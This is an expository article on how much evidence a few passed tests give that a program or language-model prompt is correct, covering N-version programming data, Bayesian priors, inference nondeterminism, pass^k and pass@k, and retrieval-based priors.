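The 1986 figures come from Knight and Leveson's original table. Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the students' programs failed at least once, but the table shows 21.

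Hardly any of the agents' programs had a failure count near the mean. More than half never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times and accounts for 56% of all the failures. Without it, the mean falls from 387 failures to 173. The worst program is right 98.95% of the time, so it had a 12% chance of passing the 200 tests. Among the students' programs, one also caused 51% of the failures.

Most of the faulty programs had errors in the same two launch conditions. Both conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct circle is the smallest one that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are identical unless the points form an obtuse triangle. Even then, the answer is wrong only if the given radius lies between those of the two circles, and the output changes only if no other group of points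 already determines the condition's result. The error is therefore systematic but causes a failure only a few hundred times in a million.

Because of this shared mistake, the 48 programs provide less evidence than 48 independent ones would. Many failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different models wrote them in different languages. A specification without those two conditions might have produced far more programs with no failures, and one with more geometry might have produced fewer.

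Some of the other failures depend on the reference program. The specification is ambiguous about how to compare certain angles. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them give different answers near a threshold. A few programs used the reading that the reference program did not, and Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures. Such details of the reference program can noticeably affect a failure rate of a few hundred per million.

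*Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post comparing the two experiments, describes the agents' error rates as much lower than the students'. It also notes that later experiments with people found much lower error rates than the 1986 one, possibly because the 1986 programmers were students. So the comparison doesn't show that agents write more reliable code than experienced programmers.

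For someone with only three tests, the 21 rejected attempts are as informative as the million cases. Twelve produced no program, and five crashed immediately. Only four ran but gave a wrong answer on at least one of the 200 tests. Of the 52 programs that ran, 48 therefore had success rates of at least 98.9%. That share is 92% before any test results are known, and three passes would raise it to 99% if the other four programs were right half the time. The agents had 15 worked examples to check their code against, so these programs were better than untested first drafts.

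### Contest programs before any debugging by others

Contest programs show what happens without such a filter. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) studied programs from the Online Judge, a website that tells people whether their solutions to programming problems are right but not which input they get wrong. The collection had more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. Van der Meulen analysed more than sixty of the problems by running the submissions on up to 10,000 inputs each.

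The most detailed analysis covers a problem called "3n+1". A sequence starts from a whole number, and each step halves the number if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until the sequence reaches 1. The program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that starts between them. Van der Meulen kept each author's first attempt unless it was wrong on every input. Of the 11,519 programs in C and C++, 5,368 (47%) were correct, 250 (2%) failed on at most a tenth of the inputs, and 5,901 (51%) failed on more than a tenth.

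Few programs in this population are nearly perfect, but many are right on only some inputs. About 26% of first attempts across all languages made the same kind of mistake, assuming that the smaller number comes first. If the two numbers arrive in random order, such a program is wrong about half the time and passes three tests one time in eight. Suppose for simplicity that all 5,901 poor programs are right half the time, and that the success rates of the 250 better ones are spread evenly between 90% and 100%. After three passes, a program then has an 85% chance of being correct and an 87% chance of having a success rate above 95%. Raising the second figure to 95% takes five passes.

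Another mistake in the same problem is much harder to find. In 237 first attempts, the program gave a length of 4 instead of 1 for the sequence that starts at 1. This changes the answer only if the range is 1 alone or 1 and 2, because any longer range that starts at 1 includes 3, whose sequence has eight numbers. A tester could try hundreds of random ranges without finding this fault, but a single test of the range containing only 1 reveals it.

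Resubmissions to "3n+1" support Bertolino and Strigini's account of debugging. Reliability improved with each new submission, but by less each time. The next attempt failed on exactly the same inputs 46% of the time when a program had two faults, and 65% of the time when it had only one. New faults appeared in only 1.9% of resubmissions.

The starting probability of correctness also varied greatly between problems. On a problem about sorting bottles into bins, 36% of first attempts failed, compared with 89% on one about making change for dollars. If every wrong program passed a random test half the time, a program that passed three tests would have a 93% chance of being correct on the bottle problem and a 50% chance on the dollar problem. The 50% figure is probably too low, because van der Meulen found that many wrong solutions to the dollar problem had just formatted the output incorrectly.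 Those programs failed on every input, so a single pass would rule them out.

Van der Meulen suggested using such data as priors, and thought that using a prior of ignorance instead seemed to "undermine the whole idea of using Bayes". The data are a limited guide to ordinary code because most of the programs have between several tens and several hundreds of lines, and little is known about who wrote them. But the data include first attempts, which the two missile-defence experiments largely leave out.

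### When correct programs are rare

A few passes can mislead badly when hardly any of the candidate programs are correct. Suppose a developer has a thousand candidates for a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a phone number is valid. Ten are correct, and the other 990 are right half the time. All ten correct programs pass three tests, and so do about 124 of the others. A program that passes therefore has only a 7% chance of being correct:

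0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/8) = 0.075.

Bertolino and Strigini criticize the classical confidence level with a similar example. They imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a series of tests that each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. Classical statistics gives 95% confidence that a program that passes is perfect. But about 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 perfect ones, so only 29% of those that pass are perfect.

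The yes/no task makes the problem worse because guessing is right half the time. If the output were a grid of colours and each faulty program were right on only 1% of inputs, three passes would leave almost no faulty candidates among the thousand. Checking more of a yes/no task's output, such as the country code as well as the verdict, also leaves fewer faulty candidates.

The table gives the number of passes needed for a 95% probability that a program is correct, for different starting beliefs.

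| Share of inputs on which a faulty program fails | 90% correct beforehand | 50% correct beforehand | 1% correct beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 8 | 28 | 72 |
| 1% | 75 | 293 | 751 |
| 0.1% | 747 | 2,943 | 7,536 |

Eleven passes are enough in the example with a thousand candidates. Lowering the starting belief from 50% to 1% multiplies the number of tests by about two and a half, while making the fault ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten. A few extra passes can therefore make up for a low starting belief when faults are common, but when they are rare, even a tester who is already 90% sure needs hundreds of passes.

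### High success rates, rare failures and perfection

Three passes rule out most programs that fail often, but they are only 1.003 times as likely with a perfect program as with one that has a 99.9% success rate. How much they certify therefore depends on which programs remain.

For ordinary small programs, the evidence suggests that most of those that pass a few tests are very good. Among the agents' programs that ran at all, a tester could certify a 95% success rate after three passes, assuming the four failing ones were right half the time. For first attempts at "3n+1", it would take about five passes. The argument's second premise, that symbolic programs have an all-or-nothing prior, is too simple, since many contest programs were right about half the time. But such programs soon fail a test, and the conclusion about moderate success rates depends only on a shortage of programs that fail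 on roughly 5% to 30% of inputs. The "3n+1" data show such a shortage for failure rates up to 10%, but the published counts don't distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 50%.

Three passes alone cannot justify the claim that a program fails on fewer than one in a thousand cases. After 200 passes, 85% of the students' programs and 98% of the agents' programs had failure rates that low. Someone who knows that a new program comes from the same source as the agents' programs could reasonably believe the claim, but the evidence for it would be the million earlier cases, and three more passes would hardly add to it.

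It is even harder to show that the program is correct on every input. A million cases without a failure still leave a 95% upper bound of three failures per million, and only 22% of the students' programs and 56% of the agents' programs passed that many without failing. A machine-checked proof can support the claim because it covers every possible input, although it establishes only the stated property. Such proofs take a lot of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports about 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, writes that the effort required still keeps such proofs rare in production software, although recent language models can speed up the work.

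## Why systems run by a language model stay uncertain

Three passes on fresh inputs are weaker evidence for a prompt than for code because the prompt has a more diffuse prior, meaning that many different success rates are plausible before any tests. People often attribute the weaker evidence to the prompt being stochastic, but they use that word for both a diffuse prior and random execution. With random execution, a prompt may accept a phone number on one run and reject it on the next, while a regular expression returns the same verdict every time. This randomness does not weaken the evidence from tests on fresh inputs.

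### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose system A is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the other 10%, while system B is right 90% of the time on every input. A tester draws a fresh input at random for each test and runs the system on it once. If s(x) is the probability of success on input x, the chance of a pass is the average of s(x) over the inputs, and this average is 0.9 for both systems. The randomness comes from the choice of input for A and from the run itself for B.

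The results are independent in both cases, so a passes and b failures in a given order have probability 0.9ᵃ × 0.1ᵇ for either system. For any success rate θ, the likelihood is θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ whether or not the system behaves randomly. A tester with a given prior therefore reaches the same posterior about θ for either system.

Random execution can occur with either kind of prior, as these examples show.

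| | Same result on every run | Result may change between runs |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing prior | Short Python script | Sorting program that makes random choices |
| Diffuse prior | Prompt with the randomness switched off | Prompt with the randomness left on |

One common way to sort a list is to pick an element at random, put the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and repeat on each part. A program that does this takes different steps on every run, but if the code is right it sorts every list correctly. Most mistakes in such a short program would make it sort many lists incorrectly, so passing a few tests is good evidence that it works.

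By contrast, a prompt's success rate can be hard to predict even with the randomness switched off. Sato's multiplication tests used settings that made the models' answers repeatable, but the success rates still varied widely with the model's size. Before measuring, a tester would have had no reason to expect one rate more than another. In the earlier illustrative samples, three passes were weaker evidence for a prompt only because of how common each value of θ was. They would be just as weak if every prompt in the sample gave repeatable answers.

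Random execution may help explain why prompts have a diffuse prior. A wrong rule in code usually affects a whole class of inputs, whereas a language model with a small chance of a slip on every input can have θ = 0.98 without always failing on any input. If such slips are common, they produce many nearly perfect prompts. But a prior measured on real prompts already reflects this, so a tester who uses that prior should not discount the passes again because the runs are random.

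### Switching the randomness off

According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the deliberate randomness comes from drawing each token, or piece of text, at random. The language model scores every token that could come next, and software converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. If engineers fix the generator's state, the model, the input text and the details of the arithmetic, the output is the same every time.

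If system B's result on each input is fixed permanently, it will be right for about 90% of inputs and wrong for the rest. System B then behaves like system A, but its θ barely changes, so three passes on fresh inputs give as much evidence about θ as before.

Developers more often set the temperature to zero, which makes the decoder always pick the token with the highest score. This creates a new program, whose θ may be higher or lower than the sampled version's.

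Even at temperature zero, a hosted model may give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding, which can make a result depend slightly on the order of additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding discards the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

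The order in which a server adds numbers depends on the batch size, which is how many requests it processes together, and this changes with the traffic from other users. A different order can change the last digit of a token's score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, this difference can decide which one is chosen. Every later token then follows from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results down to the last bit.

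Engineers can remove this effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for serving language models, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's own version.

Servers often save work by storing intermediate results for the opening part of a text and reusing them when the same opening appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse is another cause of varying output, even at temperature zero and with only one request handled at a time. The experiment used 80 multi-step episodes in which a model used software tools. Repeated runs matched in every token without reuse, but with it the small model Qwen2.5-7B departed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit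 weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

On a separate set of school mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. For the problems whose answers changed, s(x) is between 0 and 1, even at temperature zero, but θ hardly changed.

Other changes to the server can affect θ. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. After a shift that large, a tester should treat the system as a new program, even if the model and prompt are the same.

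If a prompt program looks things up, its output can also vary with what it finds. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random number generator doesn't stop a web page from changing. If search results vary from run to run, that variation is part of s(x). If a website changes permanently, the program's success rate may change too, and the old test results may no longer apply.

### What repeated runs reveal

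Running the same input twice can distinguish A from B. The two results always agree under A, but under B one run passes and the other fails 18% of the time, so a single disagreement rules out A. If a tester runs 16 inputs twice each and sees no disagreement, B becomes unlikely, since it would produce that result only 4% of the time.

The chance that k runs on the same input all succeed is s(x)ᵏ. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that use tools and talk with users, introduced the average of this chance over inputs as a measure called pass^k. A has a pass^10 of 0.90, because an input that succeeds once always succeeds. B has a pass^10 of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Any other system with θ = 0.9 has a pass^10 between these two values.

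This difference appears only when inputs repeat. On ten fresh inputs, each system has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. If the same customers' phone numbers are checked every day, A rejects the same tenth of the valid numbers every time, while B rejects each valid number occasionally.

System B is easier to improve. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raises its success rate from 90% to 97.2%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 99.1%. Voting does not help System A, because A gives the same wrong answers on every run.

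System A is easier to repair. Suppose a program fails on one phone number and the developer changes the program. If it was like A, a single pass on that number shows that the change worked. If it was like B, the old version would have passed a rerun 90% of the time anyway. The developer would need 29 straight passes before the old version's chance of doing as well fell below 5%.

To estimate pass^k for one input from n runs with c successes, testers calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

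estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If five of six runs succeed, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate for four runs is 0.33. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power gives 0.48. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky record raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The Beta model with a uniform prior gives 0.38.

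Repeated runs can also show how a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested the language model Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 business problems before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.62, though the measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 problems. Over all 507 problems, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

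### New inputs or repeated runs

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between new inputs and repeats. Suppose they run M inputs N times each and average all the results. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of this average as an estimate of θ:

variance = V/M + W/(MN).

Here V is the variance of s(x) between inputs, and W is the average of s(x)(1 − s(x)), the variance that remains when the input is fixed. V/M comes from which inputs the tester happened to draw, so repeating runs on the same inputs doesn't reduce it. More runs do reduce W/(MN), the variation from chance in individual runs, whether they are on new inputs or the same ones.

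V and W always add up to θ(1 − θ), which is 0.09 when θ = 0.9. System A has V = 0.09 and W = 0, system B has V = 0 and W = 0.09, and the middle system has V = W = 0.045. The table gives the standard error, the square root of the variance, for different ways of dividing up 100 runs.

| Plan | System A | Half and half | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 1 run each | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
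| 20 inputs, 5 runs each | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| 10 inputs, 10 runs each | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

If only the number of runs matters, one run on each new input is never worse than any other plan. Repeats become worthwhile when new inputs are expensive, for example because an expert has to work out the correct answer. Milletarì and Kundu leave the division of a budget to future work, but the best number of repeats follows from their formula. If each new input costs c and each run costs r, the total cost is M(c + Nr). The variance for a given budget is smallest when

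N = √(cW / (rV)).

Suppose an answer key costs a dollar per input and a run costs a cent. For the half-and-half system, the best plan is ten runs per input, which gives a variance 40% lower than spending the same money on one run per input. For system A, W = 0, so repeating a run on the same input adds no information. System B has V = 0, so the tester needs only one input, run as often as the budget allows.

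A tester who feeds repeated runs into the Beta update as if they were separate tests will be overconfident. Three passes by a regular expression on the same string are really one test. More generally, comparing variances shows that MN runs are worth about

MN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ = V/(V + W),

tests on separate inputs. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 problems with 20 runs each, the success probabilities came from an even spread between 0 and 1, which makes ρ equal to 1/3. The 400 runs were therefore worth only about 55 separate tests.

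If the tester only wants to know how a system does on a fixed list of inputs, the V/M term disappears because no other inputs matter. Repeated runs can then make the estimate as precise as the tester likes.

### A separate posterior for each input

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), Kher, Wu and colleagues study fixed lists of inputs. They give each input its own Beta distribution and update it with the passes and failures from repeated runs on that input. From the posteriors they calculate the average and lowest success probabilities, and the number of inputs whose success probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Their work builds on *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues.

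They apply the model to four benchmarks and compare repeated runs with a single run at temperature zero:

- GAIA consists of questions that require web searches. The single run answered 17 of 27 correctly, or 63%. Repeated runs gave an average of 54%, and the most likely number of questions with a success probability above 0.9 was only 6.
- MT-Bench asks a judge to choose between two models' answers. The single run favoured GPT-4o-mini over GPT-4.1-nano on 41 of 80 prompts, which looks like a tie. But the judge favoured GPT-4o-mini more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and GPT-4.1-nano equally consistently on about 20 others.
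- ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The single run failed 4 of 15 chores, but the agent completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts.
- JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4o-mini nearly always refused most of them. With probability 0.9, however, it refused at least one less than 2% of the time.

Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability. The contrast on GAIA between 17 questions solved in a single run and 6 with a success probability above 0.9 exaggerates the problem, because the two numbers measure different things. A single run estimates the average success probability, which was 54%, or between 14 and 15 of the 27 questions. Luck could easily add two or three more. Even a run that matched the average exactly would have solved many more than 6 questions. Repeated runs were still necessary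 to find out that the agent answers many of the questions only some of the time.

When there are few runs, the number of requests estimated to be above a threshold also depends on the prior. For JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues tried five priors ranging from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), to Beta(0.1, 0.1). After five runs on each request, the choice of prior changed the average error in the number of requests above the 0.95 threshold by about 60 out of 100. This is because, after five refusals in a row on a single request, the uniform prior gives a 26% chance that the refusal probability exceeds 0.95, while Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 89%.

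The method can save runs by using the results so far to choose the next input. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the prior is uniform. If the agent has failed a question seven times out of nine, its success probability is almost certainly below 0.9, and another run would hardly matter. If it has passed a question nine times out of nine, there is still a 35% chance that the probability is below 0.9. The algorithm runs the input with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the total count. The posterior remains valid even when earlier results determine the next test.

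Compared with running every input equally often, the algorithm saved 43–44% of the runs on GAIA and ALFWorld and more than half on MT-Bench. On JailbreakBench it saved nothing at a threshold of 0.95. Five or ten refusals can't establish a refusal probability above 0.95, so nearly every request stayed uncertain for a long time and the algorithm had to keep rerunning it. With the threshold at 0.8 or lower, it saved between 54% and 84%.

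These savings measure how quickly the estimate approaches the posterior from all the stored runs. Kher and colleagues also measured the error against a simple count of inputs whose observed success rate was above the threshold. By that measure, after an average of ten runs per input, equal allocation had only 11% more error than the adaptive method on GAIA and 2% more on ALFWorld. By the original measure, it had more than three times as much. They argue, correctly, that the count is noisy with only 20 stored runs per input. The adaptive method therefore works well for approaching the posterior from all the stored runs sooner, but there is less evidence that its estimate gets closer to the truth.

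The results also apply only to the inputs tested. Kher and colleagues treat the 27 GAIA questions as fixed, so their posterior omits the V/M term for new questions. An estimate of θ for web-search questions in general has to include that term.

### Replacing pass@k with a posterior

Many evaluations of language models report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, instead of pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k makes sense when a checker can pick out the right attempt. Otherwise it can make an unreliable system look good. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@10 is about 65%.

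Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by the posterior mean of their success probability instead, and reporting a credible interval with it. With a uniform prior, a question that the model gets right c times in N attempts has a posterior mean of (c + 1)/(N + 2). Averaging over the questions gives

(N × average accuracy + 1) / (N + 2),

which rises whenever the average accuracy rises. The posterior mean therefore ranks models in exactly the same order as their plain average accuracy. What the Bayesian method adds is the interval, which still works when a model gets everything right or everything wrong.

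The test of the ranking covered 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 runs per model on each question. On HMMT 2025, the ranking by posterior mean settled into its final order after about 44 runs, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, it took 27 runs instead of 49. But the final order was the ranking by average accuracy after 80 runs, so the comparison favours the posterior mean, which estimates the same quantity. Pass@k could rank the models differently because some of them really benefit more from extra attempts.

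Telling similar models apart can take thousands of runs. In a simulation with 30 questions, Hariri and colleagues compared two models with true average success probabilities of 0.608 and 0.621. They needed 199 runs per question, or almost 6,000 runs of each model, to be 95% confident which was better. That result applies only to those 30 questions and doesn't establish which model would be better on others.

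### How consistent current models are

Kelly and colleagues tested recent models on questions that people find easy. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group of similar ones correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The average for the five models fell to 86%.

Most of that fall doesn't require randomness. The five models averaged 96.9% correct on single tries. A perfectly repeatable program with that success rate would get all four questions in a group right 88% of the time if its errors were spread independently. Kelly and colleagues found that errors within a group were only weakly related.

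Running the same question four times gives a better measure of random execution. The next table compares the results of those runs with the scores a model of the same accuracy would get if it behaved like system A or like system B.

| Model | One run right | Four runs on one question all right | If like A | If like B | All 16 runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
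| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 91.2% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 31.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves almost exactly like system A, so nearly all its errors on these questions are repeatable. The weaker models are less consistent, but even GPT-6 Luna is closer to A than to B. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-run measure came from questions a model got wrong on all six of its recorded runs, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

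Extra reasoning before the answer seems to remove many of the random errors. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of at least one right answer in four stayed at 97.9%, but its chance of four right answers fell from 97.5% to 90.7%. The benefit depends on the type of question. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its 16-run score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images.

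As models become more like system A, repeated runs and majority votes help less, and testers need more new inputs to find the remaining errors. Trying a different model may not reveal them either. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, but made only 11 mistakes in 324 runs on the other three. A tester who used only those three would have measured a success rate of about 97%.

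## Building a prior from similar programs

When a few tests are inconclusive under a diffuse prior, results from related programs can be used to narrow the prior. Suppose the developer of the phone-number prompt has already measured similar prompts for postcodes, email addresses and tax numbers, and most were right about 80% of the time. The new prompt is then unlikely to be right only half the time, whereas three passes under a uniform prior would leave that possibility open. Using earlier results helps most when labelled examples are scarce, because someone has to work out the correct answer for each new test, while the old results already exist.

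Zheng and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called RAP (Retrieved Approximate Prior). They apply it to their 60 broader prompts, each of which handles a whole domain. RAP needs a corpus of problems with known answers and a collection of other prompt programs.

### How RAP works

1. For each test problem, RAP finds the 100 most similar problems in the corpus. It measures similarity with a text embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists.
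2. It runs the new prompt on the retrieved problems and counts how often each of the other programs agrees with it, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. It keeps the five programs that agree most often.
3. It turns each program's record on the retrieved problems into a Beta distribution. A program with aᵢ right answers and bᵢ wrong ones gives Beta(aᵢ + 1, bᵢ + 1). The prior is the plain average of the five distributions.
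4. It weakens any of the five that disagrees with the new prompt's test results, by scaling down both of its parameters.
5. It caps the strength of each distribution, α + β, at 40 imagined tests. Then it adds the new prompt's passes and failures to each.

Statisticians call a weighted average of Beta distributions a mixture, and each distribution in it a component. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can represent a belief that a prompt is probably right either about 60% or about 90% of the time.

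Step 4 weakens each component using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. RAP measures the distance between the component and Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1), the posterior given a uniform prior and the new prompt's *a* passes and *b* failures. It then multiplies the component's parameters by one minus this distance.

Suppose the five retrieved programs got 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86 of 100 retrieved problems right, and the new prompt has passed three tests. All five components start with a strength of 102, which the cap reduces to 40. The posterior mean is 0.79 and the 95% lower bound is 0.65. The uniform prior gives almost the same mean, 0.80, but a lower bound of only 0.47. The retrieved programs hardly change the estimate here, but they make it much more precise.

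When the cap applies to all five components, the posterior mean after a passes in n tests is

(40 × average of the component means + a) / (40 + n).

The retrieved programs therefore count as much as 40 tests of the new prompt. Their weight in the estimate is 93% after three tests, 50% after 40, and 24% after 128.

### What the evaluation compared

The evaluation covered 24 prompts for multiple-choice questions in six subjects, 24 for code generation and 12 for household chores. The prompts ran on GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini, with or without written reasoning before the answer. The evaluation treated each program's success rate on 200 held-out problems as its true rate. It compared the prior built from similar programs with a uniform prior and with one built from every program's results on the whole corpus.

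RAP had the smallest prediction error whether or not the corpus included other problems from the target domain. Its error was smaller when the corpus included them, especially when there were few tests. Retrieving more problems generally helped, but retrieving more programs could bring in irrelevant ones.

The comparison with the uniform prior favors RAP, which has to run the new prompt on at least 100 problems with known answers to find programs that agree with it. If those problems come from the target domain, they are nearly 100 extra tests, and counting the right answers would estimate the prompt's success rate to within about five percentage points. RAP uses the prompt's answers only to choose other programs, then builds the prior from their scores. If a program agrees with the new prompt on 95 of 100 problems, their scores on those problems can differ by at most five points, so the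 new prompt's own score would often have worked as well. Zheng and colleagues don't compare RAP with this simpler method.

RAP makes more sense when the corpus has no problems from the target domain. The new prompt's score on other problems is then only indirect evidence, but the extra runs are cheap and need no new answer key. Building the priors for all the experiments cost about $300.

### Equal weights and Bayes' rule

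RAP gives the five components equal weights before the tests and leaves them equal afterwards. Bayes' rule changes them. Each component is a hypothesis about what kind of program the new prompt is, and a component that made the observed results likely should gain weight. The exact posterior weight is proportional to

wᵢ × B(αᵢ + a, βᵢ + b) / B(αᵢ, βᵢ),

where wᵢ is the prior weight and the fraction is the probability that component i gave to the results. For passes alone, it is the product given earlier for a run of successes, with αᵢ and βᵢ in place of s and f.

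An equally weighted mixture of Beta(10, 2) and Beta(2, 10) has a mean of 0.50. After three passed tests, the components become Beta(13, 2) and Beta(5, 10), with means of 0.87 and 0.33.

| | Probability of three passes | Mean after three passes | RAP's weight | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 2) | 0.604 | 0.87 | 50% | 98% |
| Beta(2, 10) | 0.011 | 0.33 | 50% | 2% |

The posterior mean is 0.60 with equal weights and 0.86 with exact weights. Equal weights leave out the fact that the three passes are 55 times as likely under the first component.

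Equal weights also lead to contradictory predictions. In this example, the distribution gives a 44% chance that the next two runs both succeed. But the method also gives a 60% chance that the next run succeeds and, if it does, a 62.5% chance that the one after succeeds, which multiply to 37.5%. Updating a fixed prior by Bayes' rule would give the same probability either way.

How much this matters depends on how much the retrieved programs' scores differ. In the example with scores from 70 to 86, exact weights would raise the posterior mean only from 0.79 to 0.80. Step 2 selects programs that behave like the new prompt, so their scores will often be close together.

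The error is much larger for the whole-corpus prior, which uses equal weights and no cap. Suppose a corpus holds two programs, one that solved 360 of 400 problems and one that solved 120. After three passes on the new prompt, equal weights give a predicted success rate of 0.60, while Bayes' rule gives 0.88. Even after 40 passes, equal weights give only 0.64. So part of RAP's advantage over the whole-corpus prior may come from the cap and not from retrieving the right programs. With exact weights, the whole-corpus prior would perform better against RAP. Zheng and colleagues used exact updating earlier in the same paper, when they applied three passes to their 700 programs of each kind.

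Equal weights have one advantage, which is that they keep the posterior wide when all five retrieved programs are poor guides. In that case, exact weighting can quickly put most of the weight on whichever program best fits a few lucky results, and the posterior becomes narrow around a wrong value. But equal weights also keep the posterior wide when the tests clearly favour one component, so a tester needs more tests than necessary to certify the prompt.

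### Using the test results twice

RAP uses the new prompt's test results in step 4 to decide how strong each component should be, and again in step 5 to update it. In a strict Bayesian calculation, the prior can't depend on the test results, because that counts the same evidence twice. The purpose is still reasonable, because if a retrieved program is a bad match, a weaker component lets the new results outweigh it sooner.

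Medical statisticians weaken old evidence in a similar way. According to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, an analyst with *a* events and *b* non-events from earlier studies can use Beta(*ra*, *rb*) as the prior, with *r* between 0 and 1. The analyst can fix *r* in advance or estimate it from the data. Fixing it in advance avoids counting the data twice, but then *r* won't change if the new data unexpectedly conflict with the earlier studies.

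With Zheng and colleagues' settings, step 4 rarely has any effect. Suppose the new prompt has passed three tests and a retrieved program got only 10 of 100 problems right. The distance between the two distributions is 0.69, so step 4 reduces the component's strength from 102 to 31. The cap would limit a component that matched the tests well to 40, so the bad match is only slightly weaker. If the three tests had retrieved 300 different problems and the program had got 30 right, its strength would still be about 91 after step 4, and the cap would reduce it to 40, the same as a good match.

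### Fitting one shared prior

A prior strength of 40 implies that a new prompt's success rate is usually close to that of the programs retrieved for it. How close depends on the programs and can be estimated from past results. Empirical Bayes methods use the results of many earlier cases to estimate the prior, including its strength.

Suppose a company has run each of many earlier prompts on two random inputs, and 80% of all runs were right. If every prompt had a success rate of exactly 0.8, then 64% of them would have passed both tests. If more than 64% did, the prompts must differ from each other, and the excess determines how strong the prior should be. For a Beta prior with mean μ, where a share q of the prompts passed both tests,

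α + β = (μ − q) / (q − μ²).

| Earlier prompts that passed both tests | Fitted prior | Mean for a new prompt after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Beta(12, 3) | 0.83 |
| 68% | Beta(2.4, 0.6) | 0.90 |
| 79% | Beta(0.053, 0.013) | 0.996 |

All three priors have a mean of 0.8. In the first row, the earlier prompts are very similar, so three passes barely change the estimate. The last row has an all-or-nothing prior, so three passes are nearly conclusive.

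Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit such a prior to records of any length. They apply it to one language model's success probabilities on many problems, to predict pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the model solves problem i in sᵢ of nᵢ attempts, the probability of that record is

C(nᵢ, sᵢ) × B(α + sᵢ, β + nᵢ − sᵢ) / B(α, β).

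They multiply these probabilities over all the problems and choose the α and β that make the product largest. An earlier method fitted the distribution to the observed success rates, which treats zero successes in ten attempts as if the true probability were near zero. The new method accounts for chance when there are few attempts. When tested against 10,000 real attempts per problem, it predicted success over large numbers of attempts better than the earlier methods did.

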